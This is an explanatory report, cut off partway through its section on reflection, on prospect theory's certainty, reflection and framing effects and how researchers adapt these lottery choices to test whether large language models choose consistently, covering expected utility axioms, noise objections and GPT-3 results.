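# Prospect theory tests of consistency in large language models: the certainty, reflection and framing effects

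## Risky choice, expected utility and prospect theory

Prospect theory describes how people choose between options whose outcomes are uncertain. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 to explain choices that did not fit expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Since 2023, researchers have given the same kinds of choice to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use three of the patterns, the certainty, reflection and framing effects, to test whether a model's answers to two or more related questions are consistent with each other.

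### Lotteries and expected utility

A lottery, or prospect, is an option that gives stated outcomes with stated probabilities. Both "$5,000 with probability 0.8, otherwise nothing" and "$3,500 for certain" are lotteries, the second having a single outcome with probability 1. The expected value of a lottery is the sum of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The first lottery has an expected value of 0.8 × $5,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $4,000, and the second has an expected value of $3,500. A risk-neutral chooser is an idealised agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value, so it would take the first lottery.

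Plenty of sensible people would take the $3,500, and expected utility theory has room for them. It replaces amounts of money with utilities, numbers that measure how strongly the chooser prefers one outcome to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P(o) × U(o),

where the sum runs over every possible outcome o, P(o) is the probability of that outcome if the chooser does A, and U(o) is its utility. Suppose that someone's utility for money grows as its square root. The sure amount then has a utility of √3,500, about 59.2, and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × √5,000, about 56.6. The sure amount wins, although its expected value is $500 lower. The flattening curve expresses an idea of Daniel Bernoulli's from 1738, that each further coin is worth less to someone who already has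 many. In Bernoulli's example a rich man may reasonably pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000, and a pauper may not.

So neither answer to this question is a mistake. Expected utility theory allows different tastes for risk and requires only that choices be consistent with one another. One choice between a sure amount and a gamble of this kind therefore cannot show that a person or a model is inconsistent. A test needs at least two choices and a rule that connects them.

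### Two axioms

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences obey a short list of rules chooses as if maximising expected utility. The most disputed of those rules is the independence axiom: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, must not change which of them the chooser prefers. In symbols close to those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), for any lotteries P, Q and R and any k above 0 and up to 1,

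P ≽ Q if and only if kP + (1 − k)R ≽ kQ + (1 − k)R.

Here P ≽ Q means the chooser finds P at least as good as Q, and kP + (1 − k)R is a two-stage lottery that yields P with probability k and R otherwise. Let P be the sure $3,500, Q the gamble on $5,000, R a payoff of $0, and k = 1/4. The mixtures are then a 25% chance of $3,500 and a 20% chance of $5,000. Under the axiom, anyone who prefers the sure $3,500 to the gamble must also prefer the first mixture to the second.

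Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, give the main argument for a rule of this kind, which they call cancellation. Only one state of the world will occur, so a chooser can ignore every state in which both options give the same result. In the example, the chooser gets nothing in three cases out of four, whichever option they pick, and faces the original choice in the fourth.

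Description invariance requires that two descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. If d and d′ are two ways of wording the choice between lotteries P and Q, then P ≽ Q under d if and only if P ≽ Q under d′. Theorists seldom state this as an axiom because it is implicit in the notation, where P denotes the same lottery however it is worded.

The certainty effect violates independence, and the framing effect violates description invariance. The reflection effect by itself violates neither, because a utility function that curves in opposite directions above and below the chooser's current position would produce reflection and still satisfy both rules. Reflection does contradict the usual assumption in economics that people always dislike risk.

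The two axioms also differ in how widely theorists accept them, which affects how much a failed test should count. Tversky and Kahneman ranked the assumptions behind expected utility theory by their appeal as rules of reason. They put invariance, which every theorist accepted, at the top, and cancellation, which many had rejected, at the bottom. A chooser who fails a certainty test can be defended, and several theorists responded to such choices by giving up cancellation. Nobody offers a comparable defence of a chooser whose preference depends on the wording.

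According to the same paper, someone who ranked lotteries by expected value alone would never violate invariance, because rewording an option does not change its expected value. That person would also satisfy independence. A language model that calculates expected values before it answers will therefore do well on all of these tests, however good or bad its judgement is on questions without numbers.

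### Prospect theory

Prospect theory divides a choice into two phases. The chooser first frames the problem, settling what the options are and which outcome counts as neutral. This neutral outcome, often the status quo, is the reference point, and all other outcomes are gains or losses relative to it. The chooser then values each framed option and chooses the one with the highest value. The theory gives a formal account only of this valuation phase. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) conceded in *Advances in Prospect Theory* that no formal theory of framing was available.

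Valuation uses two curves. The value function turns an outcome x into a subjective value:

v(x) = x^a for gains,

v(x) = −L(−x)^b for losses.

The weighting function turns a stated probability p into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g).

A lottery that pays x with probability p and nothing otherwise has the value w(p) × v(x). For lotteries with more outcomes, the 1992 version of the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount. This fixed a flaw in the 1979 version, which could rank an option above another that was better in every respect.

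| Parameter | Median in 1992 | What it does to choice |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.88 | Below 1, each further dollar of gain counts for less, which favours a sure gain over a gamble |
| b | 0.88 | Below 1, each further dollar of loss hurts less, which favours a gamble over a sure loss |
| L | 2.25 | Above 1, a loss outweighs a gain of the same size, which makes bets that mix the two unattractive |
| g | 0.61 for gains, 0.69 for losses | Below 1, small probabilities get too much weight and moderate and large ones too little |

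With every parameter at 1 the formulas describe a risk-neutral chooser.

The medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each completed three one-hour sessions at a computer. On a typical trial, a student saw a lottery and a descending series of seven sure amounts, and chose between the lottery and each amount. From those choices Tversky and Kahneman worked out the lottery's certainty equivalent, the sure amount that the student found as good as the lottery. They then fitted the curves to each student separately. They trusted the shape of the curves more than the fitted numbers. They wrote that the weighting formula approximates the data reasonably well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95.

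With g at 0.61, a 5% chance of a gain gets a weight of about 0.13 and a 95% chance a weight of about 0.79. The curve is steep near both ends and shallow in the middle, so a step from 90% to certainty matters more than a step from 30% to 40%. L matters in bets that could bring either a gain or a loss. At even odds, the students in 1992 wanted a median possible gain of about $202 to balance a possible loss of $100. When every outcome is a loss, L multiplies the values of both options equally and doesn't affect which one is preferred. Loss aversion is therefore separate from the reflection effect, though people often confuse the two.

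At the 1992 median parameters, an 80% chance of $5,000 has about 83% of the value of a sure $3,500, so the chooser takes the sure gain. If both options are losses instead, the gamble feels only about 92% as bad as the sure loss, so the chooser gambles, although the expected loss is $500 larger. If both options are gains but their probabilities are cut to a quarter, the 20% chance of $5,000 is worth about 23% more than the 25% chance of $3,500, so the chooser prefers the $5,000 gamble. This switch in preference violates the independence axiom.

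The pattern of risk-taking reverses when probabilities are small. Because the weighting curve inflates small probabilities, the theory predicts that people seek risk when there is a small chance of a gain (they buy lottery tickets) and avoid it when there is a small chance of a loss (they buy insurance).

### The three effects

The certainty effect is the extra weight a chooser gives to a sure outcome, so that preference changes when all the probabilities shrink by the same factor. The reflection effect is avoiding risk when the outcomes are gains and seeking it when the same amounts are losses. The framing effect is choosing differently depending on whether the same outcomes are worded as gains or as losses.

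Reflection changes the outcomes of a choice, whereas framing changes only how they are described. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different events, and logic doesn't require the same attitude to risk in both. "Ninety of 100 patients survive the operation" and "ten of 100 patients die" describe the same event, so a difference in outcomes can't justify a choice that depends on which sentence the chooser reads.

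Papers on language models do not always keep the two apart. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models on what they call gain/loss framing, but they produced the loss version by inserting the word "lose" before the amounts. That changes what the chooser stands to receive, so it is a reflection test in the terms used here. Their score for "frame consistency" is

1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

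where p is the share of runs in which the model picks a given option. The score is highest when preference flips completely with the sign. A risk-neutral chooser earns full marks, taking the $5,000 gamble among gains and the sure $3,500 among losses. But a chooser with a textbook reflection effect, who does the opposite in both cases, also flips and also earns full marks. Someone who takes the sure outcome both times scores zero without having broken any axiom. A low score on this measure is therefore not evidence of a framing effect.

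### How a language model becomes a subject

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. According to *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), temperature rescales this distribution, with values below one concentrating probability on the most likely tokens and values above one spreading it out. At zero, the model always takes the most likely token. Above zero, the same question can produce different answers, so researchers ask it many times and report a choice share, the fraction of runs in which the model picks a given option.

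Ge and colleagues used a typical procedure. They built their questions from three pairs of lotteries, including a choice between 3,500 for certain and an 80% chance of 5,000. They labelled the options A and B and told the model to reply with the letter alone, the letter and one sentence of explanation, or the letter and a brief mathematical explanation. In some questions, they replaced the stated probabilities with a list of past payoffs. Counting both orders of the options, there were 324 questions for each model. They asked each question ten times at temperature 1 and discarded replies that contained no valid choice. Ten runs give a coarse estimate, since a model that picks an option half the time will show a share of 30% or less in about one batch out of six. However, raising the number of runs to 50 made little qualitative difference to their results, and they drew their conclusions from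 averages over many questions.

Each run should be a fresh conversation. If the model can see its earlier answers, it may repeat them or correct for them, so the runs are no longer separate observations. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), an experiment on how carefully models treat causal claims, used an independent session for every trial for this reason. It also left temperature at each developer's default, because a temperature of zero would defeat the purpose of repeating a trial. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) warns that even a temperature of zero does not quite guarantee identical answers from commercially hosted models.

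With recent models, the experimenter may be unable to choose the temperature. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), the OpenAI reasoning models GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.2 accepted only a temperature of 1. Replies can also vary very little at a default setting. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), 23.3% of the pairs of final replies from GPT-5.6 Sol to the same prompts were exactly identical. Ten runs of such a model provide less information than ten runs of a more variable one.

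The effect of temperature on the findings seems to depend on the task. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) repeated a test of Llama-3.3-70B's preferences among 15 countries at five temperatures from 0 to 0.8 and found almost the same rankings as at a temperature of 1. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran nine laboratory experiments on business operations with models in place of people, and in one case the models matched the human result only at a higher temperature. Neither study used lotteries, so a prospect theory result at one temperature is best read as applying only to that temperature.

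Researchers also need to control for the order of the options, because a model may favour whichever comes first, or the letter A. If the sure outcome is always listed first, they cannot tell whether a model prefers safety or the first option. Ge and colleagues found that order had almost no influence on reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. It strongly influenced the conversational models they tested, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which answer directly.

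Some models can answer a lottery question with a single token when reasoning is switched off, but first write out many tokens of working, often including the expected values, when it is on. Asking for an explanation is a different manipulation that can also shift choices. In the same study, most models came closer to the risk-neutral answer when they had to add one sentence of explanation, but asking for a mathematical explanation often reversed part of this shift.

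Ge and colleagues compared each model's choice shares with those of 360 American participants. Equal shares can have different causes, because a 60% share among people mostly reflects disagreement between them, while a 60% share from one model reflects the randomness of its sampling.

### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers call a model consistent in at least three senses, and a model can have any one of them without the others.

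A model is consistent across repeated runs if it gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Ge and colleagues call this decisiveness. They measure it by finding the share of runs in which the model picks its more frequent option for each question, then averaging these shares across questions. The score ranges from 0.5, when answers split evenly between the two options, to 1. A model that always answers "A" scores 1, even though its choice changes every time the experimenter swaps the options.

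That swap belongs to consistency across descriptions, which means making the same choice when only the presentation of the options changes. The change can be in their order, their wording as gains or losses, or how the question states the odds. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) tested whether choices stay stable when a phrase replaces an equivalent numerical probability. The usual measure for gain and loss wording is the framing gap, which is the share of safe choices under gain wording minus the share under loss wording. A small gap is evidence of consistency only if the model is also decisive, because a model that picks at random under both wordings has no preference but still has a gap of zero.

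Consistency with an axiom concerns how choices from different sets of options relate to each other. In every run and under every wording, a model might take the sure $3,500 and also prefer a 20% chance of $5,000 to a 25% chance of $3,500. Such a model is consistent in the other two senses, across runs and across wordings, but it violates independence.

Choice shares complicate this last kind of test, because an axiom concerns preferences, while a share reflects both preference and noise. Suppose a model obeys expected utility theory but chooses with some randomness, following the logistic rule that Ge and colleagues use to fit their curves. Under this rule, the share depends on the difference in utility between the options, and cutting all the probabilities to a quarter also cuts that difference to a quarter. A model that took the safer option in 90% of runs would then take it in about 63%,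 a drop of 27 points without any violation of independence. The share would have to fall below 50% to show that the preference had reversed.

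## The certainty effect as a test

A test of the certainty effect needs two choices, one with a sure outcome and one without. Tversky and Kahneman illustrated the effect in their 1986 paper with small sums of money:

- $30 for sure, or an 80% chance of $45;
- a 25% chance of $30, or a 20% chance of $45.

Anyone who misses the prize gets nothing. This report calls the first choice the certainty pair and the second the scaled pair. The scaled pair is the certainty pair with both probabilities divided by four, so 100% becomes 25% and 80% becomes 20%. Economists call the two choices together a common-ratio problem.

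### Why the two choices should match

Expected utility theory leaves the zero point of the utility scale free, so let winning nothing have a utility of 0. A chooser then prefers the sure $30 if

U(30) > 0.8 × U(45),

and prefers the 25% chance of $30 if

0.25 × U(30) > 0.20 × U(45).

Dividing the second line by 0.25 gives the first, so any utility function that satisfies one also satisfies the other. If the ratio of U(30) to U(45) is above 0.8, the chooser must take the safer option in both pairs, and if it is below 0.8, the riskier option in both.

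Most people don't choose this way. In Tversky and Kahneman's results, 78% took the sure $30, but only 42% took the 25% chance of $30 over the 20% chance of $45. If the same people had answered both questions, at least 36 in every 100 would have switched from the safer option to the riskier one. Expected value can't explain the switch, because the riskier option's expected value is a fifth higher in both questions ($36 against $30, then $9 against $7.50).

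Prospect theory does predict it. With the median parameters from 1992, the four options come out as follows.

| Option | Value of the prize | Decision weight | Value of the option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure | 19.9 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 80% chance of $45 | 28.5 | 0.61 | 17.3 |
| 25% chance of $30 | 19.9 | 0.29 | 5.8 |
| 20% chance of $45 | 28.5 | 0.26 | 7.4 |

The larger prize is always 0.8 times as likely as the smaller one, but its decision weight is 0.61 times that of the smaller prize in the certainty pair and 0.90 times in the scaled pair. The smaller prize has 0.70 times the value of the larger, which falls between those two ratios, so the preference switches from the smaller prize in the certainty pair to the larger prize in the scaled pair. The weighting curve alone causes this switch. With g set to 1, both ratios are 0.8 and the same prize is preferred in both pairs, however strongly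 the value function bends.

The sure $30 is also the only one of the four options that cannot leave the chooser with nothing. A switch might therefore come from a dislike of ending up with nothing rather than an attraction to certainty itself.

### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais published the problem in 1953 as a counterexample to expected utility theory. In his best-known version, people first choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

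No utility function allows that combination either. Preferring the certain million means that

U(1m) > 0.89 × U(1m) + 0.10 × U(5m).

Subtracting 0.89 × U(1m) from both sides leaves 0.11 × U(1m) > 0.10 × U(5m), which is the condition for taking the 11% chance of $1 million. Both options lose the same 89% chance of $1 million and get an 89% chance of nothing in its place, rather than having all their probabilities shrink together. Economists call this a common-consequence problem.

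McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, trace both common-ratio and common-consequence problems to Allais. The standard common-ratio version comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which offered a choice between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000, then divided both probabilities by four. 80% of people took the sure $3,000 in the first choice, and 65% took the 20% chance of $4,000 over the 25% chance of $3,000 in the second. Researchers often use "certainty effect" loosely for both the common-ratio and common-consequence patterns.

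Allais thought these choices were reasonable and the independence axiom was wrong. Someone who turns down a certain million and then, with a 1% chance, gets nothing feels a disappointment that nobody faces in the second choice. On this view, the value of an outcome in a gamble depends on what else the chooser could have had, and the axiom rules that out.

### Putting the item to a model

The item is easy to turn into a question for a language model. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) asked "Which option do you prefer?", listed two options labelled F and J, and ended the prompt with the word "Option", so that the natural next token was one of the two letters. They then obtained the probability of each letter, and balanced the order in which the options appeared. With a chat model, the experimenter can ask for the letter alone. The two pairs should go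 into separate conversations.

There are four possible results.

| Certainty pair | Scaled pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| $30 for sure | 25% chance of $30 | Pass |
| 80% chance of $45 | 20% chance of $45 | Pass |
| $30 for sure | 20% chance of $45 | Fail: certainty effect |
| 80% chance of $45 | 25% chance of $30 | Fail: reverse certainty effect |

A model that always takes the safer option passes, and so does one that always takes the riskier option, because the test sets no standard for how much risk a model ought to accept. Some models with no considered attitude to risk can also pass. A model that picks the likelier prize will pass every time, as will one that always answers "A" if the experimenter always lists the safer option first. A model that answers at random will pass half the time on single runs, so a pass rate is only meaningful when compared with 50%.

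The amounts matter as much as the format. In *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) calculated how a hypothetical prospect theory chooser with moderately bent curves would answer 3,645 common-ratio problems, covering every combination of prizes from 1 to 10 and probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9. The chooser switched in the expected direction in only 383 problems (10.5%), and in all of these the sure amount was between 0.8 and 1.2 times the gamble's expected value. Outside that range, one option is so much better that a bent weighting curve can't change the choice.

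So a chooser built to violate the independence axiom could still score near 90% on a benchmark that draws its amounts at random. A high pass rate is informative only if the items come from the range where a violation could show up. The $30 item is in that range, because its sure amount is 0.83 times the gamble's expected value.

### The objection from noise

The table of verdicts assumes one definite answer to each question. Sampling a model repeatedly at a temperature above zero instead gives the share of samples that choose each option, and noise alone can shift these shares, as in the logistic chooser example.

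Let d be the advantage of the safer option in the certainty pair, U(30) − 0.8 × U(45). If noise of a constant size disturbs each choice, the share of safer choices is G(d), where G is a rising curve that equals one half when d is zero. In the scaled pair the advantage is d/4, so the share is G(d/4), which is closer to one half.

This pull towards 50% will make a cautious chooser seem to show a certainty effect. It will make a chooser that tends to choose the gamble seem to show the reverse, because that chooser's share of safer choices rises from, say, 10% to 37%. The second case matters for language models because a model that works out expected values will tend to choose the gamble in the $30 item, so a reverse certainty effect in such a model may be only noise.

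McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, raised this objection to decades of experiments on people. They proposed asking for amounts instead of choices. For the item above, the first question would be what sure amount is as good as an 80% chance of $45, and the second would be what amount, at a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of $45. Under expected utility theory the two answers must be equal. A risk-neutral chooser would say $36 both times. A chooser with the 1992 median parameters would say about $25.50 and then about $39.80, a gap that would be easy to detect. Noise scatters such answers around the true amount, so under suitable assumptions it doesn't create a difference between them. With 900 online participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no systematic preference of the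 kind that the certainty effect implies. The same participants' paired choices showed how noise can produce the familiar pattern in people who have no such preference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid replied that valuations are also biased. If each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, noise raises average valuations by different amounts in the two questions, so an expected utility chooser can produce almost any pair of averages. They prefer to keep using choices and apply a stricter criterion for finding a violation. Their weak test requires equal shares in the two pairs, while their strong test requires only that the same option win a majority in both. Noise of the kind described above moves a share towards 50% but never past it, so it cannot make a model fail the strong test.

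How often human experiments show the common-ratio effect depends heavily on the criterion. Of 143 earlier experimental designs, 79% showed the effect by the weak test. By the strong test, 41% showed it and 7% showed the reverse. The strong test can still detect real violations. It rejected expected utility theory in 9,727 of 10,000 simulated experiments where choices followed prospect theory.

Even a majority reversal can mislead when the answers come from a mixed group. In an appendix to the 2024 paper, McGranaghan and colleagues describe a population in which two thirds of people prefer the safer option in both pairs and one third prefer the riskier. If the cautious people choose without error in the certainty pair but at random in the scaled pair, the safer option's share falls from two thirds to one third, although nobody's preferences violate the axiom. The same thing could happen when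 a researcher pools several models, or within one model if it calculates expected values in some runs and chooses the likelier prize in others. The strong test is safest when applied to one model and one format at a time.

Two later experiments suggest that noise doesn't fully explain the certainty effect in people. For *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students in Zurich make each of 18 choices 11 times and recorded how long they took. People decide faster when one option is clearly better. If a student's answers favoured option X over option Y within every possible time limit, then every noise model that fits the data, within a very broad family, implies that the student prefers X. This test identified the preference in almost 90% of cases, and certainty effects appeared often among those preferences. McGranaghan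 and colleagues themselves found the effect in valuations in 2026, with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of probabilities. It grew as the scaling became more severe and vanished when the scaling was mild. The human effect now looks real near the classic values, an 80% gamble with probabilities divided by four, but it is less clear how far it extends beyond them.

### What this means for sampled models

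The strong test is easy to run on a model that replies with a single letter, because the letter it returns at temperature zero would also win the majority of runs at temperature 1. One run of each question at temperature zero, repeated with the options swapped, is enough. If the model writes out its working first, the final letter depends on that reasoning, which can vary between runs. The experimenter then needs many runs at the model's normal setting, usually more than ten, to show that the majority in each pair exceeds 50% by more than sampling error.

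Valuations suit models in one respect, because the researcher can ask each question in a separate conversation. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that comparing two amounts can go wrong when their errors are correlated, as they may well be when one person answers both questions in a sitting. Separate conversations remove that correlation. The researcher can then check how often the amount from one question exceeds the amount from the other, which avoids the problem with averages, though lopsided errors could still distort the result.

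But asking for a number may not measure the same thing as asking for a choice. Schneider and Shor (2016), in *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks*, asked people to choose between, price and rate for happiness the same common-ratio options. Both the answers and their consistency differed systematically between the tasks. A language model asked for an amount may also multiply 0.8 by 45. It could then answer "$36" to both questions and still switch options when it has to choose.

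A compromise is to keep the choices but vary the sure amount in steps, say from $24 to $42, and use the same amount as the smaller prize in the scaled pair. The researcher plots the share of safer choices against this amount and finds where it crosses 50% in each pair. Constant noise flattens the curve in the scaled pair but doesn't move the crossing point. If the two crossing points are far apart, the model is violating the axiom.

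### GPT-3 in 2022

In the best-known early test, Binz and Schulz gave Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, at a temperature of 1. The table below shows five of their comparisons that test the independence axiom. In each row, expected utility theory requires the same preference in both versions.

| Choice | How the second version differs | Gamble share, first version | Gamble share, second version |
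|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000 | Probabilities divided by 4 | 28.0% | 22.3% |
| 80% chance of losing $4,000 or a sure loss of $3,000 | Probabilities divided by 4 | 69.0% | 37.7% |
| Mostly $2,400, with a 33% chance of $2,500 and a 1% chance of nothing, or a sure $2,400 | A shared 66% chance of $2,400 becomes nothing | 20.5% | 38.6% |
| 45% chance of $6,000 or 90% chance of $3,000 | Probabilities divided by 450 | 6.0% | 49.3% |
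| 45% chance of losing $6,000 or 90% chance of losing $3,000 | Probabilities divided by 450 | 49.7% | 34.7% |

Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 showed a certainty effect, which they described as preferring guaranteed outcomes to risky ones even when the guaranteed outcome has a slightly lower expected value. That description also fits ordinary risk aversion, which doesn't violate the axioms of expected utility theory. The comparisons in their study are mixed.

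GPT-3 showed no certainty effect in the standard common-ratio problem. It favoured the sure $3,000 and then favoured the 25% chance of $3,000 slightly more strongly, whereas people switch to the riskier option. In the problem modelled on Allais's, the gamble's share of choices rose, as it does with people, but the safer option kept its majority. GPT-3 therefore passes the strong test on this problem and fails the weak one. Constant noise doesn't explain the 18-point shift, because removing a shared outcome leaves the difference in expected utility unchanged. The wording might explain it, because the first version called one option "guaranteed" and set it against a gamble with three outcomes, while the second compared two simple gambles.

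GPT-3 failed most clearly on losses. It mostly gambled to avoid a sure loss of $3,000, but mostly took the safer option when neither loss was certain. The majority choice reversed in the direction that prospect theory predicts.

The jump from 6.0% to 49.3% looks the most dramatic but is the weakest evidence. Dividing the probabilities by 450 leaves hardly any difference in expected utility between the options. A logistic chooser that obeyed the theory and took the gamble 6.0% of the time at first would take it 49.8% of the time afterwards, close to GPT-3's 49.3%. In the same problem with losses, the gamble's share fell from 49.7% to 34.7%, whereas constant noise would have kept it at about 50%. The safer option had a majority both times, though only barely in the first version, so this result passes the strong test.

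Another of Binz and Schulz's questions makes it harder to conclude that GPT-3 has any settled preference. It described a two-level game with a 75% chance of ending at the first level with no winnings. The model had to choose in advance between a sure $3,000 and an 80% chance of $4,000 at the second level. Overall, that is a choice between a 25% chance of $3,000 and a 20% chance of $4,000. GPT-3 took the gamble with a probability of 66.8%, compared with 22.3% when the question stated the overall chances directly. The two questions describe the same lotteries, so this is also a failure of description invariance, and a larger one than any in the table.

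On more than 13,000 other problems, GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people at picking the gamble with the higher expected outcome. Three smaller models in the same family did no better than chance, and a model that chooses at random would pass the weak test.

### Later models

Results for later models provide less direct evidence about this effect. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) asked GPT-4o for its certainty equivalent for a range of lotteries and found that the model was close to risk-neutral. A risk-neutral model would name $36 in both versions of the $30 item and pass, but the experiment didn't include paired questions of this kind. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) discusses the Allais paradox but tests models on the St. Petersburg game, a gamble with an infinite expected value for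 which people will pay only a modest sum. It uses this game because the numerical bids are easy to compare across models.

The 2025 paper also cites studies in which the biases seen in GPT-3 had disappeared from models later than GPT-3.5, and it raises the possibility that these later models have memorised famous test questions. This is a particular risk with common-ratio problems, because 48 of the 143 designs in the human literature use Kahneman and Tversky's own probabilities, and the $3,000 and $4,000 prizes appear in many textbooks. Changing the prizes and the story is easy, but changing the probabilities can weaken the test. The human effect is strongest near the classic values, so a model that passed with milder scaling might have done so only because the test was easier.

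## The reflection effect as a test

A test of the reflection effect pairs a choice between gains with the same choice between losses. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky made one from their common-ratio problem, in which 80% of people had chosen a sure gain of 3,000 Israeli pounds over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. Another group chose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, and 92% took the gamble. The table shows this problem and three others they mirrored the same way. The money was hypothetical, and 3,000 pounds was about a median monthly income.

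| Choice (riskier option first) | Share taking the riskier option, gains | Share taking the riskier option, losses |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4,000 or 3,000 for sure | 20% | 92% |
| 20% chance of 4,000 or 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% | 42% |
| 45% chance of 6,000 or 90% chance of 3,000 | 14% | 92% |
| 0.1% chance of 6,000 or 0.2% chance of 3,000 | 73% | 30% |

In every row, the majority preference reverses when gains become losses, but not always in the same direction. With large probabilities, people prefer the safer option among gains and the riskier one among losses. With tiny probabilities they do the opposite, choosing the chance of a larger gain and avoiding the chance of a larger loss, as prospect theory predicts. A test that uses small probabilities could therefore show "reverse" reflection in a model that follows prospect theory exactly.

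### Groups and individuals

Separate groups answered the two versions, so the 1979 shares don't show how many individuals would have switched. As with the certainty effect, the shares do set a minimum. In the first problem, at least 72% would have played safe with gains and gambled with losses (80 + 92 − 100). In the problem with tiny probabilities, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 43% for the opposite switch. If 60% play safe in one version and 60% gamble in the other, the minimum is 20%.

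John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker raised this objection in 1980. *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries* (Schneider and Lopes, 1985) describes the three experiments that followed from it. People chose between a gamble and a sure amount of equal expected value. The first two experiments showed no regular pattern of reversals, either in the group totals or in individuals' choices. The third used three problems and more than 200 people. Well over half of them switched in each problem, but the group's preference reversed significantly in only one. Switches from caution to risk and from risk to caution can cancel out in the totals.

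Schneider and Lopes also describe a 1982 study in which 128 experienced managers chose between one pair of lotteries, first as gains and then as losses. Among gains, 62% of the choices were cautious, and among losses, 59% were risky. These totals fit a reflection effect, but only 33% of the managers were both cautious with gains and risky with losses. If the two attitudes had been unrelated, the expected share would have been about 37%.

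Laury and Holt (2005) looked most closely at individuals, in *Further Reflections on Prospect Theory*. They gave people a menu of ten choices between a safer lottery, paying $4.00 or $3.20, and a riskier one, paying $7.70 or $0.20. The chance of the larger amount in each lottery rose from 0 to 90% down the menu. In the loss version, all the amounts became losses. A risk-neutral person would choose the safer lottery five times in each version, so more than five safe choices indicate risk aversion and fewer indicate risk seeking. Participants who faced real losses had first earned about $43 in another task, so they had money to lose.

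With hypothetical money, the most common pattern was risk aversion for gains and risk seeking for losses, shown by 26% of 81 people. With real money, 13% of 76 people showed this pattern, and the most common one was risk aversion for both gains and losses. When Laury and Holt multiplied the stakes by 15, the share showing the first pattern fell to 19% for hypothetical money and 9% for real money, though with only 32 people in each group. People were still less cautious with losses than with gains. With real money at the lower stakes, they made an average of 5.9 safe choices among gains and 5.2 among losses, which brought them close to risk neutrality but not to risk seeking.

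These rates depend on how Laury and Holt classified people who made exactly five safe choices. In the figures above they count as risk neutral, so they can't show reflection. Counting them instead as risk averse for gains and risk seeking for losses raises the rates at the lower stakes to 63% with hypothetical money and 45% with real money. Much of the support for reflection then comes from people who are close to risk neutral.

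A language model never receives or loses the money, so the natural human comparison is with people choosing between hypothetical payoffs. Even with hypothetical payoffs, only a minority of people show reflection under the stricter classification. A model that shows it in every run is far more regular than a typical person, even if both patterns are called the reflection effect.

The reflection effect also depends on the kind of lottery. Schneider and Lopes selected 60 students, half of whom had consistently preferred sure gains in an earlier questionnaire and half of whom had preferred gambles. The students then chose among lotteries with 10 to 23 possible outcomes, all with an expected value of $100, and a sure $100. The cautious half stayed cautious with gains but were not uniformly risk seeking with losses. Reflection appeared reliably only when one option had a riskless component, meaning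 a guaranteed minimum gain or loss. This suggests that part of the effect is a response to certainty, which people like in a gain and dislike in a loss. A test with a sure option in each version can't separate this response from the rest of the effect.

Asking for prices can also give a different result from asking for choices. *Prospect Theory in Choice and Pricing Tasks*, by Harbaugh, Krause and Vesterlund, used simple gambles with real payoffs. When people priced the gambles, their attitudes to risk followed prospect theory, including the reversal at small probabilities. When they chose between a gamble and its expected value, their decisions were indistinguishable from random choice.

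Other evidence is more favourable to the effect. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and replicated the results for 94% of them, so the small 1979 samples do not explain the group-level pattern. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original, however. Oliver's earlier tests had strongly supported reflection when the outcomes were years of life and given it qualified support when they were money. In *Reflecting on reflection* (2021), he reran those tests and took into account how strongly each person liked or disliked risk. The results were consistent with reflection overall.

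### Why reflection alone breaks no axiom

Suppose that someone's utility for a change in wealth x is

u(x) = √x for gains,

u(x) = −√(−x) for losses.

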